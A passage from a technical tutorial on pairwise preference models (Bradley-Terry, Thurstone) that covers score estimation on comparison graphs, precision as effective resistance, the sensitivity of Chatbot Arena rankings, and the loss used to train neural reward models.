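The log-odds are therefore λ_A − λ_B, and the multipliers are the scores. The same equation holds for repeated comparisons, because the number of comparisons multiplies every term.

The derivation depends on the assumption that only the win totals need to match. Bühlmann and Huber reached the formula from the same assumption in 1963 without using entropy. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves everyone's total unchanged. A model in which only the totals matter must therefore make both cycles equally likely, which is again the rule that odds multiply. Counting wins is still a poor way to score responses, because the totals are enough only when the analyst also knows the comparison graph and so can allow for how often each response was compared and with which opponents.

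Entropy is a debatable standard here. Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce doubted whether it applied to choice. They also warn that matching the observed totals exactly does not account for the bias that can arise in a small sample.

The formula is less well supported than the number of derivations suggests. Each derivation implies that odds multiply along paths, so if people's judgements break that rule, every derivation has at least one false premise. The derivations are most useful for showing which premise might be false.

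### Thurstone's normal curve

Thurstone himself assumed normal noise. If each response's noise has standard deviation s, the felt difference is also normal, with standard deviation s√2, and

P(A beats B) = Φ( (u_A − u_B) / (s√2) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues say that the two fitted models are usually very similar. The units of the score are arbitrary, so a fair comparison first stretches the normal curve to match the logistic one as closely as possible. The standard choice is to divide the gap by 1.702 before applying Φ, and the two curves then never differ by more than one percentage point.

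| Score gap | Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | Normal (Thurstone), rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 99.33% | 99.83% |
| 8 | 99.966% | 99.9999% |

In the tails, the two models' probabilities differ little in percentage points, but their ratio is large. At a gap of 5, the weaker response wins about 1 comparison in 150 under Bradley-Terry and 1 in 600 under Thurstone. At a gap of 8, it wins 1 in 3,000 under Bradley-Terry and fewer than 1 in 700,000 under Thurstone.

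The same is true of predictions along a path. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that A beats C 86% of the time, and Thurstone implies 87%. If both rates are 99%, the implied chance of C beating A is about 1 in 10,000 under Bradley-Terry and 1 in 600,000 under Thurstone. Telling the curves apart would take a very large number of judgements on lopsided pairs, and most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair. The choice between the models is therefore mainly a matter of convenience.

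Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, attribute the assumption of normally distributed performance to Bradley-Terry, although it belongs to Thurstone's model. Their main point applies to both, however. They let the noise differ between responses, with v_A and v_B measuring how hard each one is to evaluate, which gives

P(A beats B) = σ( (r_A − r_B) / √((v_A² + v_B²)/2) ).

The usual reward model sets every v to 1. If v were really 2 for both responses, a true gap of 2 would give a win rate of 73% instead of 88%, and the reward model would learn a gap of 1. A small learned gap can therefore mean that two responses are similar, or that they differ a lot in ways that raters find hard to judge. Sun and van der Schaar compare using one reward model for answers from many domains to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

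### The function, the label and the felt difference

The logistic function, logistic regression and the logistic distribution are easy to confuse. The logistic function σ is a deterministic function that turns a score gap into a probability. Logistic regression gives the probability that a random binary label is 1, where the label is 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. The logistic distribution describes a random quantity that can be any real number, such as how much better A feels to a rater than B.

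A quantity δ that follows a logistic distribution with centre μ and scale s is at most z with probability σ((z − μ)/s). When s is 1, the standard deviation of δ is about 1.8. If the score gap is 1, μ equals that gap and s is 1, then δ is above zero 73% of the time. The label is 1 in all of those cases, whether δ is 0.1 or 4.

Qiu and colleagues use the logistic distribution in their theory of how reward models generalise. They imagine an ideal person who gives each response y with probability proportional to exp(β r(y)), where r is the true reward and β is a constant. The rater's judgement δ then follows

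δ ~ Logistic( β r(y_A) − β r(y_B), 1/β ),

with the centre first and the scale second. They describe this as a corollary of the Bradley-Terry model, but the model fixes only the probability that δ is positive. For example, δ could be +1 whenever A wins and −1 whenever B wins. It could also follow a normal distribution whose centre gives the right win rate. Both are consistent with Bradley-Terry, and neither is logistic.

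The full distribution of δ follows if we also assume that δ is the true gap g plus noise with the same distribution for every pair. A wins when the noise is greater than −g, which under Bradley-Terry happens with probability σ(g). The noise is therefore at most −g with probability 1 − σ(g) = σ(−g). If this holds for every possible gap, the noise must be logistic with centre 0 and scale 1. A finite set of responses has only finitely many gaps, so even knowing its win rates exactly would determine the distribution function of the noise at only finitely many points.

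This extra assumption could be wrong even if the win rates fit perfectly. Raters might feel more strongly about pairs on some subjects than on others. Labels that grade the strength of a preference could then show a spread that isn't visible in the win rates.

The printed scale also seems to be wrong. An appendix to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that a logistic difference with centre μ and scale s is positive with probability σ(μ/s). With a centre of β times the reward gap and a scale of 1/β, the win probability is

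σ( β · gap / (1/β) ) = σ( β² · gap ).

But if the ideal person gives responses with probability proportional to exp(β r), the Bradley-Terry probability is σ(β · gap). For a positive β and a nonzero gap, the printed distribution matches this only when β = 1. If β is 2 and the gap is 1, the Bradley-Terry probability is 88%, but the printed distribution gives 98%. Setting the scale to 1 would correct this, as would dividing the centre by β and keeping the scale at 1/β. The error probably has little effect on the paper's main results, which concern how fast uncertainty shrinks as the dataset grows and treat β as a constant.

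Qiu and colleagues then conclude that, given B's score and one observed δ, A's score also follows a logistic distribution, centred on B's score plus δ. Reversing the direction of the original statement requires a further assumption about which scores were plausible before anyone saw the judgement. The conclusion holds if all values of A's score were equally plausible, but Bradley-Terry doesn't imply that either.

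### Near-duplicate responses

Exact copies cause no problem in pairwise data. They tie with each other and do equally well against everything else, so they get the same score. The red bus/blue bus problem arises only when raters choose among three or more options.

Near-copies are harder for Bradley-Terry to model, even when raters only compare pairs. Suppose raters split evenly between a response A and a very different response B, and someone then corrects an obvious spelling mistake in A to make A′. When raters compare A and A′, 95% choose A′, since nothing else distinguishes the two. This puts the score of A′ nearly 3 above the score of A. Because A and B have equal scores, Bradley-Terry implies that A′ also beats B 95% of the time. But a spelling mistake hardly matters to someone choosing between two different approaches to a question, and the real figure might be 52%.

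The assumption of independent noise fails here. A rater who happens to like A's approach today will also like it in A′, so most of the noise on A and A′ is shared and cancels when the rater compares them. The remaining noise is small, so a tiny difference in quality decides nearly every comparison. When either is compared with B, the noise doesn't cancel, and the same tiny difference is hardly noticeable.

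Neither normal noise nor a separate v for each response solves this, because the amount of noise depends on the pair. The general form of Thurstone's law includes a correlation between the two sensations, which would allow for the shared noise, but the usual versions of both models leave it out.

### Raters who slip

In Bradley-Terry, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Real raters misread a question or press the wrong button however obvious the better response is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed in their 2017 experiments that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the probability becomes

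P(A beats B) = 0.9 · σ(u_A − u_B) + 0.05,

which always stays between 5% and 95%.

The random-answer term limits how much a single mistaken label can affect the estimated gap. At a gap of 8, a win for the weaker response has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 under the plain model, so one mistaken label is strong evidence that the gap is much smaller. With the random-answer term, the same label has a probability of about 5%, which makes it plausible even at a gap of 8.

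It also means that observed odds no longer multiply. Suppose A is ahead of B by 3, and B is ahead of C by 3. Each pair has a win rate of 91%, or odds of nearly 10 to 1. Multiplying the odds would give 99% for A against C, but the true figure under the formula is 95%. An analyst who fits plain Bradley-Terry to such raters will underestimate large gaps between responses that were compared directly, and overestimate how often people choose the better of two responses at the ends of a path.

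The 10% figure was an assumption. The right value presumably varies with the rater and the task, and it is hard to estimate from data with one judgement per pair, because a single judgement doesn't show whether the rater made a mistake or the two responses were close in quality.

### Near certainty

Even if the model is exactly right, its predictions can be sensitive to small changes in probabilities close to 0 or 1. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines how much the implied probability for one pair moves when the probability for another pair changes slightly. Suppose two good responses, D and E, beat a weak one, F, 99% and 98% of the time, and nobody has compared D with E. Their odds of beating F are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the model implies that D beats E with odds of 99 to 49, or about 67% of the time.

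Suppose two reward models learn this data almost perfectly, but one predicts that D beats F 99.99% of the time and the other predicts 98.01%. The first model implies that D beats E 99.5% of the time, and the second implies 50%. Xu and Kankanhalli give the first model's probability for D over E as 96% in this example and 95% elsewhere, but their formula gives 99.5%, so the effect is larger than they report.

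They derive the rate of change exactly, and it simplifies to

p_DE (1 − p_DE) / ( p_DF (1 − p_DF) ),

where p_DE is the probability that D beats E, and so on. In the example this is about 22, so a small error in D's win rate against F produces an error about 22 times as large in the prediction for D against E. The denominator is the cause, because it approaches zero near certainty. In terms of scores, a win rate of 98.01% is a gap of 3.9, 99% is 4.6 and 99.99% is 9.2.

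The effect occurs only when D and E are both far from F on the same side. If D beats F 99% of the time and F beats E 99% of the time, the implied result for D against E is so close to certain that small errors hardly change it. When D and E are on the same side, comparing them through F is like ranking two grandmasters by their games against a beginner. Both win almost every game, so the ranking depends on a few upsets. More comparisons with F help only slowly, since a response with a true win rate of 98% still has a 13% chance of winning 100 comparisons in a row.

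Xu and Kankanhalli calculate what share of all possible pairs of probabilities is this sensitive, and call it non-negligible even for high levels of sensitivity. By their formula, the rate of change is above 2 for 7% of pairs and above 10 for 0.3%. These shares are small, but they apply only if all probabilities are equally common. They would be larger in a dataset that deliberately pairs good responses with terrible ones, for example to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

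Xu and Kankanhalli tested the idea by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples, and the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. No example compared the first with the third. The trained models' preference between those two swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. But some of the large swings occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, possibly, the researchers suggest, because of the language model's existing biases and difficulties in training. The steps were also coarse, since under Bradley-Terry the first animal's chance of beating the third rises from 0 to 84% over the first step alone. The experiment therefore shows that preferences can shift abruptly, but it gives only weak support for the formula.

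Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping other predictions stable. Adding a random-answer term doesn't remove this trade-off. If the term caps the probability at 95%, the sensitive region moves from just below 100% to just below 95%, where a change of one percentage point can still mean a large change in the score gap.

They also suggest collecting longer rankings, because Plackett-Luce with three or more responses has smaller sensitive regions than Bradley-Terry. However, that result describes how the probability of one complete ranking responds to the probability of another. Both models give the same probability for any single pair, so the prediction for D against E depends on the other two pairs in the same way under both. A longer ranking helps mainly when it includes both D and E, because it then compares them directly.

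## Estimating scores from a comparison graph

The Bradley-Terry formula turns scores into win rates, but an analyst starts with the wins and has to estimate the scores. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable.

Suppose raters compared responses i and j m_ij times, and i won W_ij of those comparisons. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole record is a product with one factor, σ(u_i − u_j), for each win of i over j. Its logarithm is the log-likelihood,

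ℓ(u) = Σ W_ij log σ(u_i − u_j),

where the sum runs over every pair in both orders. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). If i had a probability p of winning a comparison, a win therefore pushes its score up by 1 − p, and a loss pushes it down by p. Adding up these pushes over all of i's comparisons gives

∂ℓ/∂u_i = Σⱼ W_ij − Σⱼ m_ij σ(u_i − u_j).

The first sum is the number of comparisons i won. The second is the number i would win on average if the current scores were right. At the maximum, observed wins equal expected wins for every response, which is the condition the maximum-entropy derivation started from.

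The Elo system applies the same rule to one game at a time, according to the slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. After each game the winner gains η(1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where p is the winner's predicted chance of winning and η is the step size. An upset therefore changes the ratings more than an expected result does. The ratings keep fluctuating if η is fixed, but they converge to the maximum likelihood scores if η shrinks at a suitable rate.

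### Fitting the running example

In the first version of the example, A won three of four comparisons with B, B won two of three with C, and nobody compared A with C. If a, b and c are the scores, the conditions are

A: 4σ(a − b) = 3
B: 4σ(b − a) + 3σ(b − c) = 3
C: 3σ(c − b) = 1

The first and last equations give win rates of 3/4 and 2/3, so the gaps are again 1.10 and 0.69. The middle equation follows from these two. The fit reproduces both observed win rates exactly, as it does on any graph without loops, because each edge's gap can change without affecting the others.

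The four comparisons of A with C close the loop, and the conditions become

A: 4σ(a − b) + 4σ(a − c) = 6
B: 4σ(b − a) + 3σ(b − c) = 3
C: 4σ(c − a) + 3σ(c − b) = 2

There are now three observed win rates but only two independent score gaps, since the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. Matching the first two win rates would put A ahead of C by 1.79, while matching only A's win rate against C would put A ahead by 1.10. The fitted gap is between these two values.

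| Pair | Observed wins | Expected wins | Fitted gap | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 of 4 | 2.83 | 0.89 | 71% |
| B over C | 2 of 3 | 1.83 | 0.45 | 61% |
| A over C | 3 of 4 | 3.17 | 1.34 | 79% |

For each pair, the observed and expected numbers of wins differ by 0.17, and these differences cancel for every response. A, for instance, has 0.17 more wins over B than expected and 0.17 fewer over C. The part of the data that no scores can reproduce is thus a small surplus of wins around a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A slightly more often than expected. This surplus is unimportant here because the eleven judgements are only about 6% less probable under the fitted scores than under a separately chosen win rate for each pair.

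### Zermelo's iteration

Once the graph has loops, the equations generally have no closed-form solution. Zermelo solved them in 1929 by repeated substitution. In terms of the strengths γ = exp(u), the condition for response i is W_i = γ_i Σⱼ m_ij/(γ_i + γ_j), where W_i is its total number of wins. Dividing by the sum gives the rule

γ_i ← W_i / Σⱼ ( m_ij / (γ_i + γ_j) ).

The analyst starts with any positive strengths and substitutes them into the right-hand side to get new ones. The analyst then rescales the new strengths to add up to 1, which keeps their ratios the same, and repeats the process until the strengths stop changing.

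If every strength starts at 1, the sum for A is 4/2 + 4/2 = 4, so its new strength is 6/4 = 1.5. The sums for B and C are both 4/2 + 3/2 = 3.5, so B gets 3/3.5 = 0.86 and C gets 2/3.5 = 0.57. Further rounds bring the gaps close to their values in the solution.

| Round | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.28 |
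| 5 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 1.32 |
| Limit | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why a round never makes the fit worse. Each win of i over j adds log γ_i − log(γ_i + γ_j) to the log-likelihood, and the second logarithm ties the two strengths together. Hunter replaces it with a straight line that touches the curve at the current strengths:

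−log(γ_i + γ_j) ≥ 1 − log S_ij − (γ_i + γ_j)/S_ij,

where S_ij is the current value of γ_i + γ_j. The resulting function equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths and is never above it elsewhere. It also splits into a separate piece for each response, W_i log γ_i − γ_i Σⱼ m_ij/S_ij, plus a constant. Each piece is largest exactly at Zermelo's update. Moving there raises the lower function, so the log-likelihood must rise at least as much. Methods of this kind are called MM algorithms, for minorisation and maximisation. If a finite maximum exists, this one converges to it from any starting point.

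Zermelo's rule can be slow. Fang and colleagues describe a rearrangement that Newman published in 2023:

γ_i ← Σⱼ W_ij γ_j/(γ_i + γ_j) / Σⱼ W_ji/(γ_i + γ_j).

Newman's rule has the same solution as Zermelo's but usually converges much faster. Starting from equal strengths and updating A, B and C in turn, two passes give gaps of 0.90, 0.44 and 1.35, about as close to the solution as five rounds of Zermelo's rule. Updating every response at once may make Newman's rule diverge when the responses fall into two groups and nearly all the comparisons are between groups.

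RankCentrality, which Negahban and colleagues analysed in 2017, estimates scores with a random walk on the graph. From response i, the walker moves to an opponent with probability proportional to the rate at which that opponent beats i, so it spends most of its time at responses that seldom lose. If the win rates follow Bradley-Terry exactly, the share of time the walker spends at each response is proportional to that response's strength. On the eleven judgements in the example, the walk gives gaps of 0.92, 0.39 and 1.31. These differ slightly from the maximum likelihood gaps because the observed win rates don't fit the model exactly.

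### When finite scores exist

As a function of the scores, the log-likelihood is concave on every graph, so an algorithm that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower peak. To see this, add t·z_i to each score u_i and let t vary. The second derivative of ℓ along this line is

−Σ m_ij p_ij (1 − p_ij) (z_i − z_j)²,

with each pair counted once, and it is never positive. It is zero only if z_i = z_j for every pair that raters compared, which means that z has the same value throughout each connected piece of the comparison graph.

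On a connected graph, then, the only way to change the scores without changing the predicted win rates is to add the same constant to every score. The likelihood doesn't depend on that constant, so analysts fix it by convention. They may make the scores add up to zero or fix one score, as Chatbot Arena does by setting the model Mixtral-8x7B to 1,114 points. The log-likelihood is concave whether or not the graph is connected, although Stanford's slides give connectedness as a condition. Connectedness makes the maximum unique, if there is one, once the constant is fixed.

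Suppose raters compare A with B and D with E, but never compare A or B with D or E. Adding 100 to the scores of both D and E doesn't change the likelihood. We therefore can't tell from the data whether A is better than D, however many more times raters compare A with B and D with E.

Even on a connected graph, the likelihood may have no maximum at finite scores. If B had won all three comparisons with C, and C had no other opponents, the condition for C would be 3σ(c − b) = 0, which no finite scores satisfy. The three wins have a probability of 98% when the gap b − c is 5 and 99.99% when it is 10, and the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens.

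In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for the score estimates to be finite. However the responses are divided into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. Equivalently, the outcome graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. A group of responses can violate this condition even if each of them has lost a comparison. For example, if A and B have each beaten the other but neither has ever lost to C or D, the likelihood keeps rising as the scores of A and B increase together. The estimated gap between A and B is still finite, but the gap between the two groups grows without bound.

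Preference data often fail this test. In HH-RLHF, every response has either no losses or no wins. Strict rankings and the vote-based comparisons in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset also fail, because their outcome graphs have no cycles. Repeating a comparison helps only if the results differ. When one response's true win rate is 75%, four comparisons of the same pair all give the same result 32% of the time.

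The standard repair is a penalty on large scores. The analyst maximises ℓ(u) − (λ/2) Σ u_i², which is equivalent to assuming in advance that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The condition for each response becomes

observed wins − expected wins = λ u_i,

which always has exactly one finite solution. But if the data are thin, the solution depends heavily on λ. For two responses and a single judgement, the estimated gap is 0.67 at λ = 1, 2.13 at λ = 0.1 and 3.91 at λ = 0.01. The predicted win rates are 66%, 89% and 98%, all from the same judgement.

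The penalty also produces scores for separate components. Within a component, total wins equal total expected wins, so adding up the conditions shows that the component's scores sum to zero. Every component therefore has the same average score, even if A and B in one component are both excellent and D and E in another are both terrible. The data contain no comparisons between the components that could correct this.

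Another option is a gamma distribution as the prior for each strength. As Fang and colleagues show, it leads to a small change in Zermelo's rule:

γ_i ← (α − 1 + W_i) / ( b + Σⱼ m_ij/(γ_i + γ_j) ).

The term α − 1 acts like extra wins for every response, and b only sets the overall scale. Setting α = 1 and b = 0 gives the original rule. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that the error still shrinks geometrically when there is a prior, but that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior flattens.

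### Precision as electrical resistance

A finite, unique estimate can still be very imprecise. Its precision depends on how sharply the log-likelihood falls away from its peak, and the second derivative above measures this. As a matrix, it has a simple form. Give each edge the weight

w_ij = m_ij p_ij (1 − p_ij),

put −w_ij in row i and column j, and put the total weight of i's edges on the diagonal. This is the Laplacian of the weighted graph, L, and statisticians call it the information matrix of the model. When there are many comparisons, its inverse gives the variances of the estimates. Strictly, L has no inverse, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing, but a generalised inverse L† serves for gaps. If x_ij has +1 for i, −1 for j and 0 elsewhere, then

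variance of the estimated gap between i and j ≈ x_ijᵀ L† x_ij.

The same expression appears in the theory of electrical circuits, as *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) explains. If each edge is a resistor whose conductance is its weight, and one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j, then the voltages v satisfy Lv = x_ij. The voltage difference between i and j is the effective resistance, which equals the variance.

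The rules for circuits also make statistical sense. Resistances in series add because the errors in the gaps along a path accumulate. Conductances of parallel routes add because each route gives a separate estimate of the same gap, and combining the estimates reduces the error.

In the running example, before anyone compares A with C, the edge from A to B has weight 4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.75 and the edge from B to C has weight 3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.67. Their resistances are 1.33 and 1.5, which add up to a variance of 2.83 for the estimated gap between A and C. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 1.68. The four direct comparisons of A with C add a second path between them, and the standard error falls to 0.98. The estimated gap of 1.34 is still only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, and with eleven judgements the standard errors are themselves rough.

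Which pairs are compared can matter as much as how many comparisons are made. Suppose there are 10 responses with nearly equal scores and a budget of 90 comparisons. Every win rate is close to 50%, so each comparison adds a conductance of about 1/4.

| Design | Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Largest standard error of a gap | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 9 | 10 | 1.90 | 0.98 |
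| Ring | 10 | 9 | 1.05 | 3.4 |
| Star | 9 | 10 | 0.89 | 10 |
| Complete graph | 45 | 2 | 0.63 | 20 |

On the path, each edge has a conductance of 2.5 and a resistance of 0.4. The two ends are nine edges apart, so the resistance between them is 3.6 and the standard error of their score gap is √3.6 = 1.90. In the star, raters compare one central response with each of the others, so any two outer responses are two edges apart and the standard error of their gap is √0.8 = 0.89. The complete graph has only two comparisons per pair, but indirect comparisons through the other eight responses also help estimate each gap, and the standard error is 0.63.

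The last column gives λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which measures how well connected the graph is. Each edge is weighted by its number of comparisons. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. λ₂ is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if only a few comparisons link two large groups.

A star relies heavily on the Bradley-Terry assumption, since raters never compare two outer responses. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that, with unlimited data, a connected graph is enough to estimate a model with one score per item and a known formula for the win rates, but may not be enough under broader models that assume only a consistent order. For example, if the better response always won 75% of the time, whatever the gap, two outer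 responses that were both better than the centre would each beat it 75% of the time, and no number of comparisons with the centre could rank them.

### Error bounds for large graphs

These standard errors hold for a fixed set of responses as comparisons accumulate. If the number of responses also grows, each new response adds another unknown score, and the usual large-sample theory no longer applies directly. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved upper and lower bounds on the smallest error that any method can guarantee, for a class of models that includes both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone. The bounds depend on the eigenvalues of the comparison graph's Laplacian. They apply to the combined error over all scores, so a few responses could still have very poor estimates.

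Han and colleagues bound the error for each pair. Let n be the number of responses, κ the distance between the highest and lowest true scores, and R_ij the effective resistance between i and j, with the weights w_ij at the true scores. If κ stays bounded and λ₂ grows faster than (log n)², then for large n, with probability at least 1 − 1/n², every pair satisfies

error in the gap ≤ C · [ √( e^κ R_ij log n ) + e^κ (log n)² / λ₂ ],

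where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the graph. The first term is essentially the standard error of the pair, with an extra factor so that the bound covers all pairs at once. The second is the same for every pair and allows for the curvature of the logistic function, which the simple variance formula ignores.

Earlier bounds required stronger assumptions about the graph. Many assumed that every pair was equally likely to be compared. A 2022 bound by Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo allowed responses to have different numbers of opponents, but it grew with the ratio of the largest number to the smallest. Chen's 2023 analysis already used effective resistance, but it required a further condition that is hard to check for a given graph. In 2024, Yang and colleagues replaced this with an explicit condition involving the largest number of comparisons for any response, but that condition can be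 very hard to satisfy if the graph is unbalanced.

Han and colleagues drop the equal-probability assumption, the degree ratio and the extra condition. They illustrate the difference with an unbalanced graph of n responses, in which raters compare each of two central responses L times with each of the n − 2 others. Their theorem requires L to grow faster than (log n)², while the condition from Yang and colleagues requires it to grow like n⁴ (log n)². Ignoring constants, these expressions are about 48 and 5 × 10¹³ for 1,000 responses.

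The second term can also be larger than the first. In the same graph, suppose the central responses have scores of log 2 and −log 2, and all the others have scores of 0. Han and colleagues show that the estimated gap between the two central responses has a random error with standard deviation 3/√((n − 2)L) and an average overestimate of 3/(4L). With n = 2,048 and L = 10, the random error is about 0.02 and the overestimate is 0.075. The random errors average out over the thousands of indirect routes between the two responses, but the overestimate does not, because it has the same direction on every route. A standard error from effective resistance alone would be badly misleading here because it leaves out the overestimate.

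Their simulations show the same problem on random graphs. The items compared most often can have the most accurate scores but the least reliable confidence intervals. Raising the comparison rate of 20 out of 8,192 responses reduced the average error in the score gaps among those 20 from 0.34 to 0.039, but the nominal 95% confidence intervals covered the true values much less often. Coverage for the remaining pairs stayed close to 95%.

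Errors can still be large on graphs of realistic size, even though they are guaranteed to vanish eventually. In another simulation, the true scores covered a range of about 3, and each response had about 34 comparisons at n = 2,048 and 96 at n = 16,384. The largest error in the estimated gap between any two scores averaged 4.08 in the smaller graph and 2.31 in the larger one, which has 134 million pairs. Most pairs had far smaller errors, but an optimiser that searches for the highest score tends to select such outliers.

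Han and colleagues also used the graph of professional men's tennis from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches. They fitted scores to the real results, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated new results on the same graph. The standard errors of the score gaps ranged from 0.10 to 0.64. For nine pairs they examined closely, four of which had never met, the 95% intervals contained the true gap in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations. The error that the second term accounts for was at most about a tenth of the standard error, much smaller than the bound suggests. The simulated results followed Bradley-Terry exactly, so the experiment tested the estimation but not the model.

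### A few votes at the top of Chatbot Arena

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes in Chatbot Arena can change which model comes first. This is despite the graph having few nodes and very many comparisons, which should make its scores precise.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much the gap between two models' scores would change if each vote counted slightly less. They then drop the votes whose removal would shrink the gap the most, which may include votes on other models. They start with the models whose scores are closest, and they refit the scores without the dropped votes to check that the order reverses. Every reversal they report is therefore real, though the search could miss others. The search takes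 less than three minutes on a laptop for a dataset of about 50,000 votes.

Effective resistance helps explain how so few votes can matter. To first order, removing a vote between models k and l changes the gap between i and j by at most the voltage difference between k and l when one unit of current flows from i to j. No voltage difference exceeds the one between i and j, which is R_ij. One vote can therefore move the gap by at most about R_ij, while the standard error is √R_ij. If the standard error is 0.03, three votes can move the gap by at most about 0.0027, less than a tenth of a standard error, so a lead that three votes can reverse is far too small to distinguish from a tie.

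The finding undermines the practice of announcing a single winner when the leading scores are nearly equal. Huang and colleagues report that sensitivity depends on the margins between scores. The finding doesn't mean that the scores as a whole are fragile or that the influential votes are wrong. They choose the most damaging votes on purpose, and three random votes would rarely change anything.

Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons, were notably more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because of its expert raters and carefully written prompts. They found no consistent difference between rankings based on human votes and those based on language models' judgements.

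### Choosing which pairs to compare

Whoever collects the data can often choose the pairs, and effective resistance shows what another comparison is worth. With the scores held fixed, extra comparisons never increase any resistance, a result known as Rayleigh's monotonicity principle. If the gap between i and j has variance R, one more comparison of the two adds a parallel resistor and lowers the variance to

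R / ( 1 + p(1 − p) R ).

An extra comparison helps most when it links responses that the graph connects only weakly. On the path of 10 responses, one extra comparison between the two ends lowers the standard error of the difference in their scores from 1.90 to 1.38. An extra comparison between two neighbours lowers that same standard error only to 1.89.

The win rate p also matters, because the information in a comparison is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a win rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Comparisons near 50% are therefore the most informative (Stanford's slides), and one at 50% carries about 25 times as much information as one at 99%.

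Comparing only close rivals also has a drawback, because it turns the graph into a long path from the best response to the worst. Suppose a rater can make two comparisons to estimate the gap between two responses' scores. The rater can compare them directly twice, or compare each of them once with a third response whose score is halfway between. If the two scores are equal, the estimated gap has a variance of 2 with the direct comparisons and 8 with the indirect ones. If the better response wins 99% of the time, the variance is about 50 with the direct comparisons and about 24 with the indirect ones. The two methods are equally good at a win rate of about 97%, and below that direct comparison is better, even when one response is clearly ahead.

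Deciding where to add comparisons is simpler in a well-connected graph. Han and colleagues show that if raters compare each pair at most once and λ₂ is large, the effective resistance between i and j, with edges weighted by comparison counts, is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i is the number of comparisons that involve i. For responses of nearly equal quality, the standard error of the estimated score difference is then about 2√(1/d_i + 1/d_j). If one response has 100 comparisons and the other has 5, doubling the 5 lowers the standard error from 0.92 to 0.66, while doubling the 100 lowers it only to 0.91. New comparisons should therefore go mainly to the responses that have had the fewest.

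The win rates are unknown at the start, so a data collector has to start by comparing a broad range of pairs, then use the first estimates to choose later pairs. The likelihood keeps the same form if those choices depend only on judgements already recorded. The standard errors are less reliable, because their formulas are derived for a graph fixed in advance.

Choosing pairs well can't make up for having very few comparisons. For four equally good responses to one prompt and six independent judgements, the best design is to compare every pair once. The estimated difference between any two scores then has a standard error of 1.41 in log-odds. One standard error on either side of a tie covers win rates from about 20% to 80%, so scores estimated separately for each prompt would be mostly noise.

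## From separate scores to a neural reward model

A table of separate scores has no entry for a response that nobody has compared, and its entries are mostly noise when each response has only one or two comparisons. A reward model replaces the table with a function r(x, y) that computes a score from the text of the prompt x and the response y. The function may have billions of parameters, but every comparison in the dataset helps to set them.

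In the usual construction, as Lambert describes it, a language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, taken at the last token. A small final layer, the reward head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the score.

### The loss and one training step

Suppose a rater preferred the response y_w to the response y_l. The loss for this comparison is minus the logarithm of its Bradley-Terry probability:

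L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. If p is the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇L = −(1 − p) · ( ∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l) ).

The same factor, 1 − p, scaled the update from each win when every response had its own score. It is largest when the model gives the labelled preference a low probability, so the labels that most contradict the model change it most, even if they are mistakes.

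A toy reward model with two features shows what a single training step does. Suppose the features are how specific a response is and how long it is, with weights of 0.1 and 0.4. A rater prefers a response with features (2, 1) to one with features (1, 2). The model scores them 0.6 and 0.9, so it gives the rater's choice a probability of 43%, and the loss is 0.85. The features differ by (1, −1), so with a step size of 0.5, the weights change by 0.5 × (1 − 0.43) × (1, −1), to 0.39 and 0.11.

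| Response | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (2, 1) | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Rejected | (1, 2) | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Other prompt, specific | (3, 1) | 0.70 | 1.27 |
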